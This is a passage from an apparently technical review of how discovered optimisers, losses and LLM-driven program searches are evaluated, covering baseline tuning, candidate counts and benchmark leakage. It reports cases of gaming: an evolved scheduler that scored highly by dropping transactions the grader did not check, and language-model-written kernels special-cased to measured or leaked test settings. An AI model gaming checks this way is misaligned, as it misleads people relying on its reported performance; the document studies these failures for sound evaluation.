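No optimiser was more than about 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, although several papers had claimed a factor of two. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best were only about 1.1 times as fast. Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly faster, but it fell further behind as models grew. It stores less information per weight than AdamW, so it may still be the better choice when memory is limited.

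Lion worked best with a weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so using either value for both would have been unfair to one of them. Even among tuned optimisers, the margins are small. Doubling the learning rate of Soap, one of the fastest, removed its lead over a slower competitor.

Equal tuning makes a comparison fair only for the conditions under which the tuning was done, so careful benchmarks can still disagree. According to Wen and colleagues, the concurrent *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) ranked AdEMAMix and Mars above Muon, while their own results put Muon ahead of Mars. They attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, since the other study did its most extensive tuning with at most 100,000 tokens per update and they used at least 400,000.

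### Learning rates for optimisers written by a language model

In Goldie and colleagues' 2025 comparison of search methods, tuning differed between two kinds of discovered optimiser. Before the search, they tuned a learning rate for plain gradient descent or Adam in every environment, including those they later used as unseen tests. The optimisers that a language model wrote used these rates, but the evolved networks had no learning rate to tune because they compute the size of each update themselves.

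For optimisers based on plain gradient descent, the tuned learning rates ranged from 0.00025 on the pole-balancing task to 1.17 on the simplified Space Invaders, with 0.053 on the simulated robot Humanoid. A single rate could hardly have worked in all of these environments. Goldie and colleagues acknowledge that the language model's success "effectively relies on few-shot meta-test evaluation", meaning that the optimiser used information from earlier training runs in the test environments.

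The language model's simple optimiser, which did best on the discovery environments and elsewhere, therefore had an advantage. A fairer test would scale the evolved network's updates by a constant tuned with the same number of trials. It would also include plain gradient descent with the tuned rates, to show whether the language model's changes improved performance.

The asymmetry is smaller for the LPO losses, because Goldie and colleagues tuned the underlying optimiser for all of them in each environment. If they tuned it with PPO, the losses closest to PPO may still have benefited slightly. They recommend language-model proposals only if the user can tune hyperparameters in the new environment, which is sensible but adds work for the user.

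### RLDiscover's gains and its baselines

In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite five parts of existing reinforcement learning algorithms, such as the loss and the exploration bonus. They ran a separate search for each task. Each search generated 240 candidate programs, screened them in short runs and trained the last five for the full length with three seeds. The starting algorithms were PPO, a deep Q-network and soft actor-critic (SAC), a common method for continuous control.

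The evolved programs beat the starting algorithm in all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. For SAC, the median gain over 17 tasks was 39.8%. Baselines and evolved programs trained for the same number of steps (one million for SAC), so longer training doesn't explain the difference.

The largest gain, a factor of 363, came from a task in which a robot arm pushes an object. The mean return rose from 5 to 1,825, where Li and colleagues treat 4,500 as the upper end of the scale. The three evolved agents scored 240, 776 and 4,459, so only one learned the task well. If the baseline had scored 50, which is still almost complete failure, the factor would have been about 36. The evolved program clearly did better than the baseline, but the ratio is so large mostly because the baseline return was close to zero.

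The SAC baseline was the team's own implementation, and it was weak on several tasks. On HalfCheetah it scored 5,094, while CleanRL's open-source version scored 11,002 when Li and colleagues trained it under their own protocol. That run is a better comparison than published scores, which come from other evaluation protocols. The evolved program scored 9,054, which is 78% above its starting point but still 18% below the unmodified CleanRL version.

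They had open-source versions for nine robot locomotion tasks and repeated the search from these stronger starting points. The medians over these nine tasks, calculated from the reported returns, are:

| Evolved program | Compared with | Median change in return |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved from the team's own SAC | The team's own SAC | +20.1% |
| Evolved from the team's own SAC | Open-source SAC | +0.4% |
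| Evolved from open-source SAC | Open-source SAC | +2.6% |

The top two rows describe the same evolved programs. Replacing the baseline removes almost all of the median gain, though the programs still beat the open-source version on five of the nine tasks.

The searches that started from open-source SAC improved the return on all nine tasks, which suggests a real effect. But six of the nine gains were smaller than the combined variation between seeds. The largest gains were 27% on Ant and 20% on two other tasks. Overall, the search seems to improve a good implementation slightly in most cases and occasionally by a lot.

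Even the open-source comparison doesn't involve equal tuning. Each search used about 87 GPU-hours on its task, while neither SAC version was tuned for the task. A full evaluation with three seeds takes about 5.8 GPU-hours, so the same compute could have fully evaluated 15 SAC settings, or put 240 through the screening process used for the programs. Without such a comparison, we can't tell how much of the gain required new code. The median gain for PPO, 83.6%, is particularly hard to interpret because Li and colleagues reused the budgets and hyperparameters from SAC without adjusting them.

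All 26 headline results come from the tasks used in the search, so they are meta-training results. For a held-out test, Li and colleagues retrained agents with each of four evolved SAC programs on eight other locomotion tasks. The programs beat the team's own SAC in 22 of these 32 cases. They beat open-source SAC in 10 when the scores are converted to a common scale.

The programs might still generalise despite the lower count, because they ran inside the weaker implementation and could also improve the stronger one on unseen tasks. Testing this would require inserting each program into the open-source code and comparing the result with the unmodified version.

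### The value of a rule that needs no tuning

Someone who has discovered a new objective might argue that comparing it with a tuned baseline is unrealistic. Many users can do only one training run, and an objective that works immediately is more useful to them than one that performs better after 20 trials. In the invented example above, they should choose the discovered objective, which leads by 0.13 after a single trial.

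AlgoPerf supports this reply. On the seven tasks that both methods completed, the self-tuning version of Schedule-Free AdamW was about 10% faster than a baseline with five trials per task. However, a claim to need no tuning holds only if the designer fixed the settings before seeing the test tasks. The hand-designed method should also be run with a configuration chosen with similar care, such as the AdamW settings that came second in the 2026 results.

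Equal numbers of trials also don't mean equal compute. On the advertising task, Rezk and colleagues measured 1.48 seconds per VeLO step on their hardware, compared with 1.07 seconds for NAdamW. On the molecular graph task, VeLO took about as long per step as a simple hand-designed method. Because the overhead varies by task, a single factor can't correct for it, and researchers need to measure compute on each task.

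Discovery cost matters as well, but it can pay off over many tasks. Let $C$ be the discovery cost, and let $k_D$ and $k_B$ be the number of runs per task, including the final one, that the discovered objective and the baseline need to reach the same performance. If these runs cost $c_D$ and $c_B$ each, the search pays for itself after

$$M = \frac{C}{k_B c_B - k_D c_D}$$

tasks, provided the denominator is positive. For example, suppose a search costs 87 GPU-hours and a run of either method takes 1.9. If the baseline needs five runs per task and the discovered objective one, the search pays for itself after 12 tasks. This argument could apply to VeLO, which anyone can reuse. It doesn't apply to RLDiscover's headline results, because each came from a new search on the task in question. There, the discovery cost is really a tuning cost, and the baseline should receive the same amount.

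### Choosing a fair comparison

The right comparison depends on what the user of the objective can afford:

| Comparison | Budget on each new task | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both untuned | One frozen configuration per method | Which is better for someone who can't tune? |
| Both tuned | The same compute for each method | Which is better at this tuning budget? |
| Full cost curve | Every budget up to a stated limit | At what budget does the better choice change? |

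If neither method is tuned on the meta-test environments, the baseline should still not run on a software package's defaults. The researcher can tune it on the meta-training environments, where the discovered objective also got its constants, and then use one fixed configuration for all meta-test environments. Ideally, this tuning uses as much compute as the discovery did. If discovery took as much compute as it did for VeLO, the researcher can stop when further tuning no longer helps and report the compute used for both tuning and discovery.

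If the researcher tunes both methods on each new task, the evaluation protocol's tuning rule should give each one a reasonable search space. A tuning run that diverges still counts towards the budget.

Plotting performance across the full range of tuning budgets takes the most compute, but the resulting curve includes the other two comparisons as points. Its horizontal axis should show compute, including any overhead per step, rather than the number of trials. A researcher without enough compute for the whole curve could measure it on one or two meta-test environments and use a single shared budget on the rest.

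## Audits of search: how many candidates were tried

The search that produced a discovered objective is harder to check than a baseline, which anyone can retune and compare again. The finished objective doesn't show how many others its designers scored and rejected. That number, the candidate count, affects how much of the winner's score is likely to be luck.

### What belongs in the count

The count includes every run, not just the one that produced the winner, so it can grow quickly, as this invented search log shows:

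| Stage | Candidates scored |
|---|---|
| Pilot run with an early prompt | 60 |
| Run abandoned because scores stopped improving | 140 |
| Two runs with a revised prompt | 400 |
| Last run, started from the best earlier candidate | 200 |
| Tuning of three finalists, 20 settings each | 60 |
| Total | 860 |

A team that describes only the last run would give a count of 200, less than a quarter of the total.

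The abandoned run belongs in the count because the team gave up on it after seeing its scores. If it had gone well, its best candidate could have ended up in the paper. Prompt revisions also matter because a researcher who reads the scores and adds a hint to the prompt passes information about the environments into the next run, much as information passes between generations within a run. Candidates that the team eliminated after a short test count too. Candidates that crashed before producing a score can't be selected, so the log can list them separately.

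If all candidates were independent and equally good, the winner's score would be inflated on average by 2.75 standard deviations with 200 candidates and 3.20 with 860. Undercounting by a factor of four therefore changes the estimate by only about a sixth. A bigger problem is that the last run started from an earlier winner, which the team had picked partly because it got lucky. An auditor can't tell this from the total number of candidates, and so also needs to know which runs built on which.

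Some choices people make between runs add no candidates but can affect the result more than the search does. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) packed 26 circles into a square using ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites earlier programs. The system's default prompt contains the best known result and several hints about good arrangements. All three runs with this prompt matched the result that ShinkaEvolve's designers had published, but only one of three did with a prompt that contained almost no hints. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a difference this large in favour of the default prompt about 20% of the time.

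For a problem called the uncertainty inequality, where lower values are better, several search methods had improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem by hand so that programs could search a larger class of functions. With the same budget, every method they tested reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. The designers of a loss-function search make comparable choices when they decide which inputs the loss can use and which hand-designed loss to start from.

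### From 30,000 functions to a few dozen

The search that found the optimiser Lion evaluated 30,000 functions for a single seed, according to Goldie and colleagues, even though it started from hand-designed optimisers. It made random changes to symbolic programs, which seldom help. Language models make more sensible proposals, so searches that use them generally evaluate "on the order of tens of algorithms". These smaller searches are much more practical in reinforcement learning. Sygkounas and colleagues used 25 training runs per candidate. At that rate, a search as large as Lion's would need 750,000 runs.

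Newer searches with language models have tried far more than tens of candidates. Sygkounas and colleagues tried at least 960 update rules, and RLDiscover tried 6,240 programs across 26 combinations of task and algorithm.

A search that tries few candidates can still produce a large inflation. For equally good, independent candidates, going from 30 to 30,000 only roughly doubles the expected inflation, from 2.0 to 4.1 standard deviations. Noise in the scores matters just as much, and reinforcement learning scores are often noisy. For example, Jaswal and colleagues' inflated success rate for the robot arm came from a search with only 30 candidates.

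Gideoni and colleagues found a similar problem in searches for scaffolds, which are programs that answer a question through a series of calls to a language model. Three search methods each evaluated about 50 to 90 scaffolds on questions from a 2024 mathematics competition, asking every question three times. The accuracy of the chosen scaffolds dropped by more than 10% on the 2025 competition. The accuracy of a simple hand-designed scaffold, which takes the most common of several answers, dropped by only about 5%, so harder questions probably explain part of the decline but not all of it. The chosen scaffolds also scored lower on the 2024 questions when evaluated ten times instead of three, which shows that they were chosen partly by luck.

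Evaluating every scaffold many times would be expensive. Gideoni and colleagues recommend evaluating all of them roughly and then the top 20% more thoroughly, which they estimate would cost half as much as evaluating them all thoroughly. The same approach would work for training objectives, with fresh seeds in the second stage.

### What recent papers disclose

Preference optimisation trains a language model on pairs of answers so that it favours the ones people preferred. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and Holt (2024) had a language model propose loss functions for this training and gave it the scores of earlier ones as feedback. They called the best one DiscoPOP. The abstract reports successful transfer to held-out tasks but doesn't include the number of loss functions they scored.

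*Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that the search for DiscoPOP optimised the loss directly on the final task. The search score is therefore a meta-training result, and the evidence for generalisation has to come from the held-out tasks. The paper describes the opposite approach, which searches for a loss on simulated robots and then uses it on language models. The success of such a loss on language models can't come from selecting a lucky score, provided its designers didn't use language-model scores to choose it.

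Sygkounas and colleagues disclose much more, but their count is only a lower bound. They divided the population of update rules into islands that evolve separately, and each island produced 24 new rules per generation. They don't give the number of islands in their description of the experiments. The four searches would have scored 960 rules with one island each and 3,840 with four.

The team also ran searches with two other values of a parameter that controls how strongly the search favours dissimilar parents. Their best scores were about 0.50 and 0.56, compared with 0.65 to 0.69 for the value used in the main experiments. If the team chose the main value after seeing those results, the rules from the extra searches belong in the count of candidates tried. The same applies to the rules that Claude 4.5 Opus wrote, which the team excluded from further analysis because they scored much lower.

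After the search, Sygkounas and colleagues tuned the constants of the best rules by trying random settings, but they don't report how many. They then reported each rule's best performance after tuning on ten environments, five of which were not used in the search. If they chose settings by the scores on those five, they used those environments for meta-validation, not meta-testing. Despite the tuning, one of the two final algorithms had a higher average return than PPO on three of the five search environments but only one of the five new ones. The other algorithm beat PPO on two in each group.

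Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaEva*, make it easier to work out how many candidates were tried. They study searches in which a language model writes heuristics for problems such as finding a short route through many cities. For each search, they list the number of new heuristics per generation, the number of generations, the total number of evaluations and the held-out problems. One search for routing heuristics generated ten in each of ten generations, so it scored about 100 candidates.

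Their method makes the count harder to interpret. To save compute, it tests all candidates on a few problems, eliminates the weak ones and tests the rest on more. The scores of eliminated candidates are therefore noisier than those of the survivors. The method also includes the early results in the later averages, so any luck that helped a candidate survive the first cut remains in its final score. Retraining a discovered objective with fresh seeds at each stage would avoid this.

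| Search | Count | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Not in the abstract | The winner is the best of an unstated number |
| Sygkounas and colleagues | At least 960 update rules | Unknown number of islands and tuning settings |
| Nguyen and colleagues | About 100 to 500 heuristics per search | Candidates face different numbers of problems |
| Oved and colleagues | 8,000 programs per method and task | Some high scores come from invalid programs |
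| Gallego | 10 to 15 programs per search | 65 of 66 possible searches finished |

### What forty runs revealed

Researchers usually report one to three runs of a search method. That is too few to reveal a change like the one in *Evolution or Illusion?*, where EvoX rose from last place to first on Cloudcast with 40 runs. Each run made 200 proposals, so Oved and colleagues collected 8,000 for each method on each task, or 120,000 across three methods and five tasks.

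The best way to divide a given number of proposals into runs varied too. With about 800 proposals on PRISM, a task about scheduling requests to language models, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 proposals, and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. An auditor therefore needs both the number of runs and their length, because the same total can describe very different searches.

The additional runs also exposed a fault in the scoring. One task was to schedule database transactions so that they finished as quickly as possible. The best program from the method AdaEvolve scored 21,277, about four times as much as any earlier result, but it scheduled only one transaction from each set of 100. The scoring code checked for duplicate transactions but not for missing ones. OpenEvolve's best program exploited the same fault less obviously, by dropping about 45 transactions from one of three sets.

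Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs ended with the extreme version. A researcher who picked one run at random would have had a 5% chance of seeing it, and one who picked three would have had about a 15% chance. So a small study would probably have missed the fault, and one large enough to find it could have reported the faulty program as a breakthrough. Harder search led to a higher score and a useless scheduler, which is a clear case of the meta-level Goodhart effect. Because such faults can greatly affect the best score, researchers should inspect the winning program before interpreting its score.

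### Programs that worked only in the measured settings

Gallego audited searches for faster kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each proposed kernels for 22 tasks from scientific computing and cryptography, and 65 searches finished. A search measured each proposal in a few settings, such as three problem sizes, and kept it if the overall score improved. Gallego then ran each search's final kernel once in a held-out setting.

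In 53 searches, the final kernel was at least 5% faster than the starting one in the measured settings. Sixteen of these wins failed to transfer. Ten of the 16 kernels were slower than the starting kernel in the held-out setting, two gave wrong results, and four were within 2% of the starting speed. Repeated timings generally differed by less than 1%, so measurement luck can't explain the larger failures. The table gives the number of cases of each type and the speed of one example relative to the starting kernel:

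| Type of failure | Cases | Example, measured settings | Example, held-out setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the measured settings | 9 | 8.14 times as fast | 0.90 times as fast |
| Wrong elsewhere | 2 | 36.5 times as fast | Wrong result |
| Fitted to statistics of the data | 3 | 6.87 times as fast | 1.02 times as fast |
| Harmless | 2 | 1.40 times as fast | 1.01 times as fast |

Most kernels of the first type checked for the measured settings and used a fast method for them and a slow one for other settings. The task description for the example in the table forbade building particular settings into the kernel as constants. The winning kernel complied by reading the setting at run time and choosing its method to match. Another kernel was 2.10 times as fast in the measured settings but 0.34 times as fast in the held-out one. It didn't check the setting, so searching its code for suspicious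 conditions would not have found the problem. It relied on a subroutine that needed a lot of fast memory, and it called that subroutine three times per thread in the measured settings but 15 times in the held-out one, where the memory ran out.

The kernels that gave wrong results contained errors in parts that no measured setting had used. The kernels fitted to the measured data relied on a pattern in it. In the example above, that data was spread evenly over many groups, whereas the held-out data was concentrated in a few. The harmless cases were real improvements, but in the held-out setting the starting kernel already ran about as fast as the hardware allowed. The same lack of headroom can make a good objective appear to overfit.

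Three task descriptions accidentally revealed the held-out setting, and four winning kernels passed the held-out test by including a special case for that setting. Gallego counted these kernels as successful transfers, so the 30% failure rate understates how often kernels were fitted to known settings.

To test the effect of these disclosures, he ran new searches on the three tasks with all three models, once with the original descriptions and once with the held-out setting removed. Removing it eliminated all four special cases that came from the disclosure. The number of kernels that passed the held-out test hardly changed, going from seven of nine to eight of nine. On most tasks the general kernels worked just as well in the held-out setting. But one task required different arithmetic in the held-out setting, and GPT-5.5's kernel for it went from 2.31 times the starting speed to 0.68 times,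 a failure to generalise that the disclosure had hidden.

Removing the setting from the prompt didn't always stop the model from writing code for it. On a task about digital signatures, GPT-5.5 wrote special cases for a range of standard sizes, including the held-out one. It optimised all of them equally well, so the kernel was 20.8 times as fast in the held-out setting. A test environment from a well-known suite has the same weakness, because the language model may be able to reproduce its name, reward scale and number of actions without any hint.

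The grades involve some judgement. Claude Fable 5 assigned them and had to cite a specific piece of code or measurement for each, and Gallego reviewed them. A second language model, which saw neither the paper nor the first grades, agreed with Claude on the exact type of failure in 15 of 21 cases and on whether the failure was harmless in 18.

All experiments used one chip and, apart from a few repetitions, one search per task and model. If the 53 wins were independent, the 95% interval for the failure rate would run from about 20% to 44%, but the three models worked on the same tasks, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Gallego repeated three of the searches. One repeat produced almost the same good kernel, one did not reproduce the earlier win, and one failed again at almost exactly the same held-out speed but for a different reason. The repeated failure suggests that failing was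 typical of that task.

### Comparing search with simple sampling

A search method may have contributed little to its best result if the same number of independent proposals would have produced one as good. Gideoni and colleagues tested two simple alternatives to evolutionary search. In independent sampling, a language model writes many programs from the same prompt and the researcher keeps the best. In sequential sampling, the model writes a batch of programs, then another batch after seeing a random selection of those that ran successfully. Neither method uses scores to choose which programs the model sees.

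Gideoni and colleagues compared sequential and independent sampling with ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary search method, on nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 each. Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of them, and independent sampling did so on four. Both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimisation problems from programming contests, where each method could generate 50 programs. In ten machine-learning competitions with 24 hours each, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system designed for such competitions, on six. The evidence from the mathematical problems is limited because the researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. It is a reason not to assume that evolutionary search is better, but it doesn't show that sampling is generally better.

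Independent sampling also makes selection easier to analyse, because the simple formulas for the best of $C$ candidates apply. An evolutionary search has to improve on independent sampling by enough to justify the harder analysis.

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, reply that these baselines don't consistently beat both ShinkaEvolve and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve in any of the areas tested. Their own method is almost as simple. In each round, a language model writes up to 512 edits of the best program so far, and the best edit replaces that program if it scores at least as well. On circle packing, the method slightly beat AlphaEvolve after 14 rounds, or 7,168 edits. It also narrowly beat AlphaEvolve on a second problem, but on a third it stayed about 4% behind and did no better than repeatedly editing the original program.

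The two groups agree that much of the machinery in evolutionary systems is unnecessary. They disagree about whether the model should build on the best program so far, and the answer seems to depend on the problem. Beck and colleagues gave each method the same number of model responses and ran it three times per problem. But the proposal counts for their best runs leave out some of the effort. They also tuned the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the responses are, and used early experiments to choose the number of rounds. Their best results used different time limits for running the programs, and longer limits could improve scores considerably.

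Two search methods can also make the same number of proposals but use different numbers of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 600 runs on the five tasks above. An evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, because the prompt contained earlier programs and the system sometimes made additional calls. An independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. With the same number of tokens, independent sampling therefore gets about six times as many attempts.

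On this basis, the evolutionary methods beat independent sampling by at most 5% in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method. They led by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the same geometry problem, where repeatedly improving a good program kept producing gains. Sampling had almost stopped improving at the largest budget but evolution had not, so evolution's lead might grow with more tokens.

Oved and colleagues are right that tokens are a fairer measure, but counting them made less difference than removing invalid programs. In the transaction task, the new check reduced AdaEvolve's score from about five times that of sampling to 1.02 times. After this correction, comparing at equal tokens instead of equal proposals lowered evolution's average lead across all 15 combinations only from 9% to 7%.

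### From kernels and schedulers to losses and rewards

In a search for training objectives, tokens are usually a small part of the resources used. Even at 39,000 tokens per proposal, 24 new rules would use less than a million tokens, while one generation in Sygkounas and colleagues' search took 120 GPU-hours. It is therefore better to compare such searches at equal numbers of training runs than at equal numbers of tokens, although token counts should still be recorded.

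The 30% failure rate from kernels can't be applied to losses and rewards, but some of the same failures can occur. How likely they are depends on what information the objective receives. DiscoPOP replaces one fixed function in a standard loss, so it receives little information about the dataset, but the update rules that Sygkounas and colleagues evolved are complete programs. Their prompt listed the five search environments with the number of observations in each, which ranged from two to 17 and was different for each environment. A rule could therefore have identified each environment from its input size alone. There is no evidence that the final rules did this, but DiscoGen's agents did hard-code the input sizes of their meta-training datasets.

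Other failures would be harder to notice in an objective than in a kernel, because a kernel's output is either right or wrong, but an agent trained with a faulty loss may still learn something. For example, a search that used only discrete actions would miss an error in a rule's code for continuous actions. On a robot task, that error might only lower the agent's return, which looks like ordinary poor performance. Training is also much noisier than timing a kernel, so a failed transfer could result from lucky seeds in the search or from overfitting to the search environments.

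The comparison with sampling applies more directly, but it would take a lot of compute. One search by Sygkounas and colleagues took about 300 hours on four GPUs, and testing an equal number of independent proposals would take about as long. A check that needs less compute reuses candidates from the search. Their first generation consisted of independently sampled rules, so they could retrain the best of these and the final winner with fresh seeds in new environments. If the two performed about equally well, the later generations had mostly improved the fit to the search environments.

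## Benchmark histories: what reuse across papers leaks

Counts of candidate objectives usually cover a single paper, but researchers also read one another's results. When many papers reuse the same benchmark environments, earlier test results shape later designs. A test set can therefore influence an objective even if the objective's designers searched on other environments and ran the test only once.

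Suppose ten groups each add a different input to a learned loss, and none of the inputs helps on average across the intended environments. Each group searches in its own grid worlds, then tests the finished loss once on the same four games. As in the theory section, the accidental fit to a single environment has a standard deviation of 0.10, and every group uses enough seeds to make training luck negligible. Each measured lead then has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the largest of the ten leads is 0.077 on average.

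An eleventh group reads the ten papers, adopts the input with the largest lead and tests its own loss on the same games. If the accidental fit comes from the input, this group will again measure a lead of about 0.077. The result looks like a replication, although the true lead is zero. Each of the eleven groups can truthfully report that it never searched on the games and tested on them only once.

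### Which environments served which purpose

An environment is held out only relative to a particular objective, so the same suite can have different roles in different papers. Oh and colleagues tested LPG on Atari in 2020, and Jackson and colleagues did the same in 2023 with GROOVE, their version of LPG with selected discovery environments. Goldie, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced the learned optimiser OPEN in *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* and ran separate searches on MinAtar (simplified Atari games), the Ant robot in the Brax simulator, and grid worlds. The table covers these papers, the 2025 comparison of search methods, the time-aware rule TA-LPG and the two versions of DiscoRL. The last column shows where one objective was tested on environments used to discover another.

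| Environments | Discovery | Testing | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | DiscoRL | LPG, GROOVE | **All 57 games** |
| ProcGen, DMLab-30 | Disco103 | Disco57 | **Both suites** |
| MinAtar | OPEN, LPO | LPG; OPEN and LPO when discovered on Ant | **The same four games** |
| Brax robots | OPEN and LPO, on Ant | OPEN and LPO when discovered on MinAtar | **Ant** |
| Grid worlds | LPG, TA-LPG, OPEN | OPEN, TA-LPG | **Three of LPG's grid worlds, used to test OPEN** |
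| Crafter, Craftax | None of these | OPEN, LPO, DiscoRL | None |

In their 2025 comparison, Goldie and colleagues discovered losses and optimisers, including OPEN, on MinAtar's four games. They used the same games to test LPG, which was discovered on grid worlds. A MinAtar score therefore measures how well LPG transfers to new environments, but how well OPEN fits the environments it was discovered on. Ranking the two by that score would favour OPEN.

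The last row may soon change because DiscoGen can assign Craftax to meta-training. An objective could then be discovered in an environment that earlier papers used only for testing.

### Researchers' choices

Published scores influence which inputs, search spaces and methods later researchers use. For example, one of OPEN's inputs is the fraction of training completed, and Goldie and colleagues say the success of the time-aware versions of LPG and LPO inspired them to include it. Part of that success was TA-LPG's performance in Minigrid. They then used three Minigrid mazes as unseen tests for OPEN. The search never ran in Minigrid, but one of the inputs was inspired partly by earlier Minigrid scores.

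This shows that information could have leaked, but not that the leak inflated OPEN's result. OPEN also beat Adam in LPG's grid worlds and, when both had been fitted to the same grid worlds, in Craftax-Classic. An input that helped only in Minigrid would hardly explain those results. Measuring the input's contribution would require repeating the search without it, then comparing the optimisers found with and without it, both in Minigrid and in environments that were not part of the evidence for using it.

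Goldie and colleagues used a shortened version of Breakout, one of the MinAtar games, to test the effect of removing inputs. They trained 17 optimisers for each variant and evaluated each with 64 training runs. Removing the input for dormancy, a measure of how inactive a neuron has become, hurt performance badly, which is good evidence that the input helps on Breakout. A later designer who adopts the input for that reason and tests on Breakout is using a game that already influenced the design.

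Atari has played a similar role for methods of choosing discovery environments. GROOVE had a higher mean score than LPG on 39 games, a lower one on 17 and the same on one. If the two rules were equally good and the games independent, a split this uneven would occur only about 0.5% of the time, so luck probably doesn't explain it. But the evidence for GROOVE's method comes partly from its success on Atari, and Goldie and colleagues later suggested similar methods for improving OPEN. A future version of OPEN that uses them would need a test outside Atari to show that the benefit is general.

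People can also turn a discovered rule into a hand-designed one. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) analyses LPO's learned network and presents a short formula based on that analysis as a new algorithm. If LPO had an accidental fit to its discovery environments, the formula may have inherited it. A later paper could use the formula as a hand-designed baseline without mentioning that it came from a search.

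### Warm starts

Researchers had used PPO on simulated robots and Atari games for years, and Brax and MinAtar contain newer versions of some of those tasks. A loss that starts close to PPO's can therefore suit Ant or Breakout before the search has scored any candidates.

The space of possible losses can also favour PPO. LPO's search covered only part of the Mirror Learning framework, which includes PPO. This restriction probably makes the search easier and its results more stable, but it also means that good performance on familiar tasks is partly due to human work that a count of candidates doesn't include.

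Comparing the result with unmodified PPO under equal tuning removes much of this problem, because subtracting PPO's score largely cancels any fit to Ant that PPO and the discovered loss share. The fit does not cancel in a comparison with a search that started from random weights, so the researcher should then report how much each search improved on its own starting point.

Starting from an empty file removes the given algorithm, but a language model may still know it. In a DiscoGen experiment, agents that started from working baseline code succeeded in 92.4% of attempts, compared with 75.4% for agents that started from empty functions. The agents with baseline code had an Elo rating of 1101, against 899 for the others, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 76%. Failed attempts may account for part of that lead. Goldie and colleagues also observed that algorithms developed from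 baseline code often stayed close to it, so they probably kept the original algorithm's benefits.

Discovered rules can serve as starting points in the same way. Some of the distilled networks in Goldie and colleagues' 2025 comparison imitated an OPEN optimiser found by a search on MinAtar. MinAtar was therefore a discovery suite for these networks too, even though their imitation training used no MinAtar data.

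### Language models that already know the benchmark

A language model's training data may include a benchmark's source code, the algorithms that work well on it and their best settings. The model's first proposal can then contain information from thousands of earlier experiments. The problem is worst when the training data covers the test environments more thoroughly than the discovery environments, because a good test score may then reflect recall rather than a transferable discovery.

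Goldie and colleagues suggest this kind of knowledge as one reason o3-mini's simple optimisers succeeded in their 2025 comparison, since the model's training text may have covered gradient-based optimisation well. They also point to the easily understood inputs and the tuned learning rates, and the experiment did not separate these explanations. The model's failure with OPEN's larger set of inputs fits the first explanation, but the task may also just have been harder.

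Sygkounas and colleagues tried to steer their language models away from familiar algorithms by banning several standard mechanisms during the search, including separate policy and value networks and the usual ways of estimating future reward from a learned value. The two best rules instead used short-range planning with a learned model of the environment, and the team describes them as new combinations of existing mechanisms. The models therefore still used known ideas, but the ban changed which ones.

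The ban also didn't remove what the model had already learned about the tasks. After the search, a language model received each rule's code and the specifications of the evaluation environments, then proposed a range for every internal constant. HalfCheetah and the other tasks are standard benchmarks with many published results. If the model remembered which values usually work, it could have used them in the tuning stage.

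None of these experiments measures how much prior knowledge raises the score of a discovered objective. Gallego's kernel audit comes closer, because GPT-5.5 wrote special code for a held-out size even after he removed that size from the prompt. But that was a single task, and the code was no faster at the other standard sizes, so we can't infer from it how often recall would inflate the score of a loss or update rule.

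DiscoBench's first results avoid one form of contamination because Goldie and colleagues tested the agents before publishing the benchmark. The models' training data could not have included its task descriptions or its choice of held-out datasets. Many of the datasets and environments had been public for years, however, so the training data could have included information about them. The agents still failed often, so any such exposure did not guarantee success.

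### ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and Kaggle

Image classification offers strong evidence that a benchmark can remain useful after years of reuse. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) closely followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, then tested existing classifiers on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

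The models largely kept their order on the new test set, and an improvement on the old set usually came with an even larger improvement on the new one. If researchers had gradually fitted their models to the old images, the newer models should have lost some of their lead over the older ones. Recht and colleagues conclude that the drop occurred because the new images were slightly harder, not because the old ones had been used repeatedly. In terms of the meta-generalisation gap, most of the drop affected the baselines as well, and the newer models' advantage grew.

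Kaggle competitions offer another way to test for overfitting from reuse, because the public leaderboard and the final ranking use separate test data. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two for more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, even though participants had repeatedly used the public scores to improve their submissions.

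These studies give good reason not to assume that every old benchmark has lost its value. They also show that a lower score on new data is weak evidence of leakage without a comparison between old and new methods. But both studies compare data of the same kind, so they don't show that the best classifier for ImageNet is also best for medical scans. People often assume that broader kind of generalisation when they use Atari results to support claims about reinforcement learning in general.

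### Do the same reasons apply to environments?

A large test set leaves little noise to select on. The standard ImageNet test uses 50,000 images, so a classifier with 75% accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. For a discovered objective, the independent test items are environments rather than episodes or seeds. The table shows how much the best of 100 equally good, independent candidates would gain from selection, again with a standard deviation of 0.10 for accidental fit to an environment:

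| Test set | Standard error | Expected inflation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 50,000 images | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Atari, 57 games | 0.013 | 0.033 |
| MinAtar, 4 games | 0.050 | 0.125 |

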